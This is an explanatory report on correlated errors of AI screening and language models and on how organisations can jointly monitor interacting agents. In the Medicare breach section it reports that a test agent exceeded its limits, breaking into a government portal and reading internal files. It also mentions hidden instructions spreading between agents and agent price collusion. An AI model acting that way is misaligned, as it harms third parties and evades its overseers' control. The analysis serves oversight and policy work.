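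The researchers then reran failed Claude runs with a check that stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read all its waiting messages. This check requires access to only one agent's inbox. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of reruns with the check, compared with 46 percent of reruns without it. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62 and 30 percent.

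## People rejected by every model

The agents in the previous section affected one another by undercutting a price or filling a calendar. Decision systems can also fail together without interacting, if they misjudge the same people.

### Three screeners with the same error rate

Suppose three employers each use a different model to screen job applicants, and the same 1,000 people apply to all three. Everyone is qualified, so every rejection is a mistake. Each model rejects 200 people, or 20 percent. If the mistakes are independent, the share that all three models reject is

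0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 8 people. If the models agree perfectly, all three reject the same 200.

| Models that reject a person | People, independent mistakes | People, perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| Three | 8 | 200 |

An audit of any one model finds a 20 percent error rate in both cases. If the standard allows that rate, all three models pass. A more thorough audit of one model wouldn't reveal the failure, which depends on whether the other two reject the same people.

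Comparing models in pairs also can't show how many people every model rejects. Suppose there are three models and each pair has 40 rejections in common, the number expected if mistakes are independent. Those could be the same 40 people for every pair, all rejected by all three models, or different people for each pair, with nobody rejected by all three. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail.

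Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is the most accurate choice for each employer alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which particular people or groups get bad results from every decision-maker, and hypothesised that sharing training data or models increases it.

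### Commercial systems that failed together

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) sets out a method for measuring how often every system fails the same person. Ecosystem-level analysis examines all the systems a person might deal with, using a table called the failure matrix, which has a row for each person or case and a column for each system. The entry F[i, j] is 1 if system j gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An ordinary audit averages one column, while ecosystem-level analysis looks for rows that contain only ones.

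The researchers used records from 2020 to 2022 of commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The records covered three services for each of three tasks: identifying the emotion in a face, recognising a spoken command, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. The table shows three of the 11 datasets, along with the rate expected if the services erred independently, which is the product of their three error rates.

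| Dataset | Error rates of the three services (%) | All three wrong, if independent (%) | All three wrong, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3, 34.3, 38.8 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7, 25.9, 47.2 | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Chinese reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0, 15.1, 18.1 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

In all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The rate at which all three failed was often about half the error rate of the most accurate service. In those cases, a person failed by the most accurate service would have had only about an even chance that at least one of the other two worked for them.

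Improving one service did little for the people whom every service had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service made a net gain of about 300 correct answers on the 12,000 Chinese reviews. But it made no net progress on the reviews that Baidu's and Google's services both got wrong, where it corrected 78 mistakes and made 78 new ones. Across all the improvements studied, cases that both other services got wrong made up 27 percent of the mistakes a service could have corrected, but only 10 percent of those it did correct. Such cases may be harder to fix, but an audit of the improved service would show only the overall gain.

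On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and by a wider margin than two models did. For the darkest skin tones, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent, while for the lightest they were both wrong 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

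### Errors shared by language models

Employers may not avoid the problem by using language models from different companies, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

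Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from 2024 rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all offered the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

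Newer models still share many errors. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, and any mistakes in the answer key would also count as shared failures.

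*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Between leading models and open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07. A leading model from another company may therefore add little independence, and a less similar model much more.

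Shared errors also make agreement between models a poor safety check. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a failure common to every model looks like corroboration. Engineers can find a faulty GPU because its results differ from those of healthy GPUs, but if most models share a mistake, the model that differs may be right.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had ten open-weight models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine models chose the other one more than half the time. If each model were equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the others, about 1 percent of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6 percent with the models' base versions and 17.3 percent after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

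Exclusion at the interview stage doesn't necessarily mean unemployment. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a job market in which a common algorithm matches more applicants to their first choice. The favoured applicants get many offers, and the firms they turn down have to hire someone else. Kim and colleagues' simulations produced a similar result for applicants who found a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that the argument from exclusion holds only if there is an affordable alternative that reduces exclusion instead of moving it to other people.

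### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on real applicants from pymetrics, a company that screened candidates for 156 employers. The data cover 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. A model for the position then compared each applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. The researchers couldn't see the employers' final decisions. They counted a missing recommendation as a rejection because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

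Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, roughly 3 percent (0.418⁴) would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received none, which was also more than chance would explain, but this was only about 20 of 522 people.

These rejections were partly due to shared models, since 42 models served more than one company. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models often judged the same performance, and one bad day could affect applications for almost a year.

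The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But when the simulated applicants applied only to a plausible range of positions, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

### Who can fill in the table

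Building a failure matrix for hiring requires several employers' decisions about the same applicants, a common identifier to match them, and evidence of whether each decision was right. Each employer has only its own column. It usually can't see where else an applicant applied, and it never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Toups and colleagues add that no single decision-maker is responsible for people whom every system fails, so none has much reason to look for them.

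Merging everyone's totals doesn't solve the problem and can hide other failures. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found such a ratio for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions. They needed separate results for each position to find this disparity, and linked results for each person to find repeated rejection.

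Applicants know at least part of their own row of the matrix. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes a man who eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. But one person's rejections can't establish how common the pattern is. If researchers asked volunteers for their records, people with many rejections might be the most likely to respond.

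Shared test sets avoid the privacy problem, because testers can give every system the same cases and record every result. Kim and colleagues note that leaderboards already have the necessary data and urge leaderboard operators to track correlations continuously. But test cases may not resemble real applicants, and testers often can't get access to commercial hiring software.

A vendor that serves many employers is in the best position to detect repeated rejection on its own, at least among its clients. Outsiders need its cooperation. The pymetrics researchers got their data under an agreement that expired at the end of 2025, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They recommend that regulators consider using their investigative powers to obtain such data, and that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. New York City already requires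 companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that few studies have examined correlations between algorithms.

### Hard cases and shared errors

The three-screener example assumed everyone was qualified. But ten employers may all reject someone because that person can't do the job, in which case they are right to agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't rule this out.

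They did compare their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of total rejection there was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had made the fictional applicants about equally appealing, so employers had few real differences to agree about. The comparison therefore can't establish that shared software caused the repeated rejections at pymetrics.

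Even when every rejection is a mistake, some cases may be harder than others. Suppose a quarter of the applicants in the three-screener example have unusual careers, and each model wrongly rejects 50 percent of them but only 10 percent of everyone else. Each model still rejects 20 percent overall. If the models' mistakes are independent within each group, the share that all three reject is

0.25 × 0.5³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.032,

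four times the 0.8 percent in the original example. Toups and colleagues found that differences in difficulty could reproduce their results too, but only if about a quarter of cases had roughly 3.5 times the average error rate.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to data from the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated the chance that model j answers item i correctly as

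Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i),

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Once they allowed for differences in difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some models agreed slightly less than expected.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model were a copy of the same one, each question would look either very easy or very hard, and the method would find no excess agreement. Something like this happened when Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, whose errors then looked almost unrelated. The correlations emerged as they added other companies' models. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so the answers alone can't show whether models agree more than difficulty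 would predict.

Human judgements provide an outside measure of difficulty. Toups and colleagues had labels from ten people for each image in one set of faces. Even when all or most of those people agreed on the emotion, the services failed together more often than independence would predict, so ambiguity wasn't the whole explanation. On the skin images, the models failed together about as often as independence would predict where both dermatologists were right, and more often where both were wrong. Difficulty explains more of the joint failures there, though the comparison involves only two dermatologists.

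Another approach is to check whether models give the same wrong answer. Difficulty alone doesn't explain such a match, but a tempting wrong answer could, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair of models' agreement on a question with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusts for each model's general preference among the answer options and still finds signs of shared errors between GPT and Claude models. It covers only 46 questions and notes that common misconceptions or flawed questions could also be responsible.

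The clearest comparison comes from Bone and colleagues, who showed models pairs of candidates. In each pair, they left one profile unchanged and gave the other eight combinations of name and graduation date, which suggested different races, genders and ages. After post-training, the average correlation between models in how they treated these versions differently rose by 0.09, while the correlation in their average preference for each profile rose by 0.38. Most of the new agreement therefore came from something other than names and graduation dates, probably qualifications, which also predicted the models' choices better than before. But at least nine of the ten models rejected 20.1 percent of the older versions and 14.5 percent of the younger ones, a gap that differences in skills or experience can't explain because the versions otherwise had identical profiles.

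## Monitoring across organisations

In hiring, each employer has only its own records of whom it rejected, and nobody is responsible for combining them to reveal repeated rejection. Companies face a similar difficulty when their agents deal with other companies' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute (2026) offer a framework, prepared for the Australian government, for working out who can observe a failure in such cases and who can act on it.

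### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents involved:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can read all the records, and change or stop any agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and accept common rules. Each can inspect and control only its own agents. Whoever runs the environment can observe what passes between them, and can delay or block it.
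- In open environments, agents meet on the internet without a common authority. An organisation can observe its own agents and the messages they receive, but often can't establish who sent them. It can restrict its own agents or refuse to deal with others.

A company changes tier when it deals with outsiders, not when it uses more capable agents, and it may not notice. For example, a firm that builds a customer service agent for human customers may think it governs the whole system until a customer sends an agent to make a request.

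The "population-scale monitoring gap" arises when an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern their actions belong to. In one of Reid and colleagues' scenarios, a forum post contains hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent. Each company sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service. If companies pooled this weak evidence, the same oddity at dozens of them would be hard to dismiss. Researchers have counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

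Under federated governance, the operator of the shared environment can combine the participants' data to detect failures that no single participant can see. Open environments have no such operator, so by default nobody has the combined data needed to detect these failures.

The framework is partly a forecast. When Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026, it found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, even internally. Walmart, for example, already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf.

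### Who can apply which controls

Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each type of failure and identify who could apply them. The table shows some of these controls, mostly those that concern monitoring.

| Tier | Problem | Organisation running the agent | Shared framework or public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Finding the agent at fault | Log every handoff; give each agent an identity and a named owner | Not needed |
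| Singular | Too many actions to review | Limit reviewers' workload; plant known faults to test them | Not needed |
| Federated | Records that stop at a company's boundary | Sign the records of its own agents | Provide shared identities and a log that reveals tampering |
| Federated | Population-scale monitoring gap | Oversee its own agents | Require incident sharing; combine data to look for patterns |
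| Federated | Collusion on prices | Monitor its agents' messages and reasoning | Require firms to share monitoring data; look for matching price moves |
| Federated | Untested combinations of agents | Simulate other firms' agents | Require joint tests and provide a place for them |
| Federated | Unauthorised deals | Have a person approve large commitments | Confirm terms; allow a cooling-off period |
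| Federated | Many agents reacting at once | None listed | Delay transactions; pause activity automatically |
| Open | Agents without a verifiable identity | Adopt voluntary identity standards; share warning signs | Build registries that issue and check identities |
| Open | Harmful instructions in shared tools | Treat the tools' output as untrusted | Let publishers sign their tools |
| Open | One agent posing as many | Limit dealings with unknown agents | Tie agents to verified owners; look for linked identities |

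The right-hand column becomes more important with each tier, but much of what it describes doesn't exist yet. For open environments, the technical standards for identities are mature, but there is no widely trusted body to issue identities.

Some controls also depend on firms that would rather not apply them. Sellers benefit from collusion, so Reid and colleagues argue that the shared agreement must require monitoring. Signed records, like Traccia's hashes, do not prove that the original account was true.

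Reid and colleagues list optional controls and leave each organisation to weigh the cost against the possible harm. They don't measure how well the controls work.

### Three firms and a small rise in demand

Suppose a shop, a distributor and a factory each use an agent to manage stock of the same product. Each agent orders (or makes) the amount its customers have just requested, plus any increase or minus any decrease since last week. Orders reach the next firm within the same week.

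| Week | Shop sells | Shop orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |

In a supply chain where each firm runs its own agent, sales can rise by 10 percent and stay there while production jumps by 80 percent and then falls to a third of its peak. Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. No log contains an error, because each agent followed a sensible rule. The factory's agent can't tell whether shoppers bought all 140 units in an order or whether other firms added to a smaller number. The shop's agent knows the true sales but can't see the factory. This is a relational failure, visible only when sales and production are compared.

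The shop's and factory's records are enough to detect the failure. Explaining it also requires the distributor's records, since they show that the shop added 10, the distributor 20 and the factory 40. None of these additions is clearly the mistake. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that only the whole group of agents can be held responsible for the result.

A single company that owned all three businesses could compare sales with production at any time. Separate firms under a common agreement could use the same product codes and send weekly totals to an operator, who might raise an alarm when production exceeds sales by 50 percent. The gap in week 1 is 64 percent, enough to meet that threshold. A joint test with one simulated rise in demand would also have exposed the problem before the agents were deployed.

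In an open environment, the factory might receive orders from agents it knows nothing about. It could cap the weekly increase in production or ask for deposits. Either measure would limit its losses, but the factory still wouldn't know how much shoppers were buying.

The firms need to share only one number a week, the shop's sales. If the factory applied its rule to that number, it would make 120 in week 1 and 110 in week 2. A better single monitor would be enough here, but it would need that number from another company.

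### Separate reports and joined records

Rules for sharing information can provide for separate reports, in which each company describes an incident from its own position, or for matching several companies' records of the same event. In the supply-chain example, nobody would file an incident report because nobody would see an incident.

The US standards agency NIST has documented how little monitoring across organisations happens now. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described logs scattered across separate infrastructure and were unsure where to report an AI model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing incident databases use different criteria.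 Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them.

Rao and colleagues also raise the problem of harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case is noticeable. An incident database can't add up cases that nobody reported. They identify obstacles and open questions but don't set up a reporting system or a joint record.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, each provider of a high-risk system must separately report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that only uses the system must inform the provider, so some information crosses company boundaries. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

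Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An authority that receives several reports could compare them, but the Act doesn't require companies to combine their logs. Companies also have to report only serious harm, and a failure made up of many small parts may never look serious to any one of them.

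*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on interactions and divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its recommendations include testing agents in groups, documenting how systems interact, and building infrastructure such as identifiers for agents. Identifiers would make it possible to join records, but the report is a research and policy agenda and doesn't specify who would hold a joint record or what it would contain.

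Reid and colleagues go furthest, with a federated tier that includes both compulsory incident sharing and a combined log in which shared identities link each company's part. Only the combined log would let investigators follow one task from company to company.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence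 that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Australian date | At OpenAI | In the Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Agent breaches the portal | Systems don't detect the breach |
| August 12 | Security team has recorded the breach by now | Unaware |
| September 10 | Company emails a public mailbox for security tips | Nobody notices the email |
| September 11 | Offer of a briefing stands | Staff find the email in a daily check |
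| September 15 | Offer of a briefing stands | Agency confirms the weakness |

The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

By US dates, the breach happened on June 18, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on August 11. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI discovered the breach and another 30 before it told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to checking the facts.

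The two delays need different remedies. During the 30 days, OpenAI knew of the failure while the agency responsible for the portal saw a healthy system, which is differential observability. A report to the agency would have ended this mismatch, and a 15-day deadline would have halved that delay. But no reporting deadline could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the failure.

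Better local monitoring might have caught an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal sooner. OpenAI's own records contained evidence of the breach, which the company eventually found by reviewing billions of test and training runs. The Australian government is investigating why its systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

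It's less clear whether a joint view would have helped. Besides the Medicare portal, TechRadar lists three public bodies that the agent's activity may have affected. If they had compared their logs, they might have noticed one visitor testing several sites. But the contents of those logs aren't public, and the intrusion into the portal was serious enough on its own to justify an alarm.

The case also shows that a report needs someone to receive it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* quotes a minister admitting that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI's disclosure policy put incidents involving third parties on a "Slow Track", separate from its quicker public reports.

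The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory and create an AI safety regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that they currently choose whether to notify victims. The details are unsettled, and the official recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting. The plan would collect separate reports, but a regulator that received them from several companies could look for connections between them.

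### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A second test comes from companies that collect a rival model's answers on a large scale and train their own models on them. This is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about

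16,000,000/24,000 ≈ 670

exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Any one request might also look like ordinary work. The evidence came from comparing accounts, which showed similar requests, coordinated timing and shared technical details.

Anthropic held most of the weak evidence that was pooled in this case, so it could link the accounts without seeing another developer's data. Other companies helped mainly to identify who was responsible, as some had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A copying campaign divided among several developers would be harder to detect, because each might see too little of it to act.

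Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but that uncertainty about competition law limited what they shared. Another company can use an indicator to search its own logs. This provides some of the benefit of a joint record without handing over customers' conversations, but only after one company has recognised a pattern.

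### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Financial regulators have already tried to build a very large joint record. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues cite the crash as an example of many programs reacting to one another, and put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion.

The US securities and futures regulators published a joint explanation almost five months later. An investment firm had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a Chicago exchange. The program based its selling speed on recent trading volume and ignored the price. As fast-trading firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The fall in prices spread to shares, where many buyers withdrew, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

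During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange recorded a large sale of futures but had no data on individual shares. Each stock exchange could see its own orders disappear but not why buyers were leaving every market at once. Investigators had to combine records that used different formats and often didn't identify the customer behind an order. Their explanation was still incomplete. In 2015, US authorities accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to have filled.

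The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2012 by ordering exchanges and brokers to create the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options, with the time and the firms involved. Common identifiers link the records of an order as it passes from broker to exchange, much as a trace links an agent's steps. Another code identifies the same customer at different brokers.

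The trail would still be an incomplete record of the 2010 crash, because it leaves out futures. It also can't stop a crash, since firms normally have until the next morning to report. To stop crashes, regulators introduced price limits for individual shares, which can pause trading in a falling share without information about who is selling or why. A simple local control can therefore respond quickly, and investigators can use the joint record afterwards.

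Building the trail took much longer than planned, and brokers began reporting only in 2020. The central database was expected in 2016 to cost about $50 million a year to run, but its budget had reached nearly $250 million by 2025. Brokers objected to a plan that let exchanges pass their share of the costs on to them, and a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's approval of the plan in July 2025.

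Privacy was the other main dispute. Critics argued that the government was collecting information about millions of investors whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing, and that the data would attract hackers. The SEC dropped the collection of social security numbers in 2020. In February 2025, it exempted firms from reporting individuals' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still follow a customer's code through the trail and ask the broker who it belongs to.

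### Objections to sharing, and possible answers

AI companies have similar reasons to keep their records separate. Agents' logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues add that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing.

Shared identifiers partly solve this problem. Companies could agree on a consistent code for each customer, as a single company can in its own traces, and only the firm that knows the customer would keep the name. However, a code that reveals nothing by itself may still identify someone when it appears beside exact times and details of what an agent did.

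Companies reveal less when they share summaries instead of full records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. In the supply-chain example, weekly totals were enough to reveal the failure. But a summary can remove the evidence of a failure. Suppose the two monitors from the coin example each record 100 flips and report only that 50 were heads. Those totals are consistent with anything from no matching flips to 100. The companies therefore have to know roughly what they are looking for before they decide what to leave out.

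Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty, since a rival can learn how a business works from its records of prompts, tools and prices. For some purposes, a company could use cryptography to prove a narrow fact, such as having enough money for a purchase, without disclosing its bank balance. However, such proofs cover only the facts that somebody has thought to ask about.

Competition law creates a more awkward problem, because the same data can reveal collusion and help firms collude. Germany requires petrol stations to report price changes to a central database, from which apps publish current prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German price data which found that margins rose by about 36 percent in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software. Outsiders could see this pattern in the data, but stations can also use current prices to respond quickly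 when a competitor undercuts them.

A trusted intermediary could reduce this risk by receiving detailed records and returning only warnings, or by delaying what it publishes. It would need to be independent of the firms it monitors and have clear limits on how it uses their data. Firms would also have to agree on who pays, which the operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail found difficult.

Logging could also be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. Storing every model call, reasoning step and message would be impractical, and other companies would still hold part of the record. They recommend monitoring the riskiest uses most closely. Anthropic did something similar with its safety filters, checking all traffic lightly and examining only suspicious cases in detail,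 which cut the added computation from 23 percent to about 1 percent.

Selecting only records that look risky saves money when each company can see the risk in its own data. It works less well for failures that appear only when companies combine their records, because the relevant records may look harmless to every company that holds them. Companies that keep only a sample of their records also have to choose the same cases, just as the steps of a trace have to be kept or dropped together. A shared order number makes this easy, since every company could keep the orders whose numbers end in 7.

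Srikumar and Nguyen also want a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They argue that the format should include privacy rules from the start, covering what companies record, who may read it and how long they keep it.

A central store would be a single target for thieves and a powerful tool for whoever controls it. Each company could instead keep its own signed log and release matching entries only when an authorised investigator asks for them. OpenAI and Hugging Face did a small, improvised version of this in July 2026 when they compared stolen credentials. Keeping separate logs exposes far less data than a central store. But an investigator has to suspect something before asking, so it suits explaining a known failure better than discovering one that no company has noticed.

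## What theory says about combining partial observations

Companies that agree to share records still have to work out what they can learn by combining them. Researchers studied this problem in computer networks and industrial control systems decades before anyone built agents from language models, and some of their results apply to these agents too.

### What a group of agents knows

Suppose agent A manages passwords and agent B runs backups. A's log shows that a key expires at midnight, and B's log shows that the 2 a.m. backup uses that key. The backup will fail, but neither log shows this on its own.

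Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge. In their definition, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's view. Here there are four possible situations, because the key may or may not expire tonight and the backup may or may not use it. Each log is consistent with two of them, but only one is consistent with both logs, and in that situation the backup fails.

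In general, let v_i(s) be agent i's view in situation s. The group has distributed knowledge of a fact in situation s if the fact is true in every situation s′ where

v_i(s′) = v_i(s) for every agent i.

A failure is therefore jointly detectable exactly when the group has distributed knowledge, in every run, of whether the run failed.

Messages can raise the group to higher levels of knowledge:

| Level | Meaning | When A and B reach it |
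|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Anyone with all the logs would know | Before they exchange messages |
| Someone knows | At least one agent knows | After A tells B that the key expires |
| Everyone knows | Each agent knows | After B replies that the backup uses the key |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end | Never, if messages can get lost |

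Detecting a failure only requires getting from the first level to the second. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. A programming agent might be waiting for a review while the reviewing agent waits for the programmer's tests. Each log shows an ordinary wait, and only someone with both logs can tell that neither wait will end.

Responding to a failure can require more than combining observations. Suppose two companies must replace a shared key at the same moment, and their messages may get lost. The first company proposes noon, but it won't act until it knows the proposal arrived. The second confirms, but it won't act until it knows the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. If a plan worked with k + 1 messages, the sender of the last one would have to act without knowing whether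 it arrived. The other company would then have to act even if it didn't arrive, so the plan would also work with k messages. Repeating the argument leads to a plan that works with no messages, which is impossible because the second company would never have learned the proposed time.

Strictly speaking, common knowledge is unattainable in practical distributed systems, but weaker forms are often attainable, such as those needed to act within a set time of each other. For example, the two companies could let both keys work for an hour. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a different definition of common knowledge that covers some changing situations where the traditional kind never arises.

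These definitions fit language-model agents imperfectly, because they assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its view. In the clinic experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, an agent often had every fact that made a case urgent and still booked an appointment that was too late. Halpern and Moses also count only true facts as knowledge. In the glue example, the analyst who received the message "Holds at 120 °C" knew what the researcher had written, but not how much heat the glue could withstand.

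### Logs read at different moments

Agents keep working while a monitor reads their logs. Suppose agent A has 60 credits, agent B has 40, and A sends 20 to B.

| Moment | A | In transit | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A sends the credits | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| While the message is on its way | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| After B receives the credits | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The true total is always 100. But a monitor that reads A's balance before the transfer and B's after it gets 60 + 60 = 120, though the two accounts never held those balances at the same time. If it reads both balances while the message is on its way, it gets 80, because it misses the credits in transit.

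Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, describe the same problem with a single token that passes between two processes. Badly timed records can show two tokens or none. They derive a condition that a snapshot must meet. Let n be the number of messages A had sent to B when A's state was recorded, and m the number B had received from A when B's state was recorded. A consistent snapshot needs

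n ≥ m,

because B can't have received a message that A hasn't sent. The reading of 120 breaks this rule, with n = 0 and m = 1. The snapshot must also include the n − m messages still in transit.

Chandy and Lamport's algorithm produces a consistent snapshot without a shared clock and without stopping the system. It uses markers, which are special messages that have no effect on the work itself:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else.
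2. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so immediately. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty and sends markers along its own outgoing channels before any other message.
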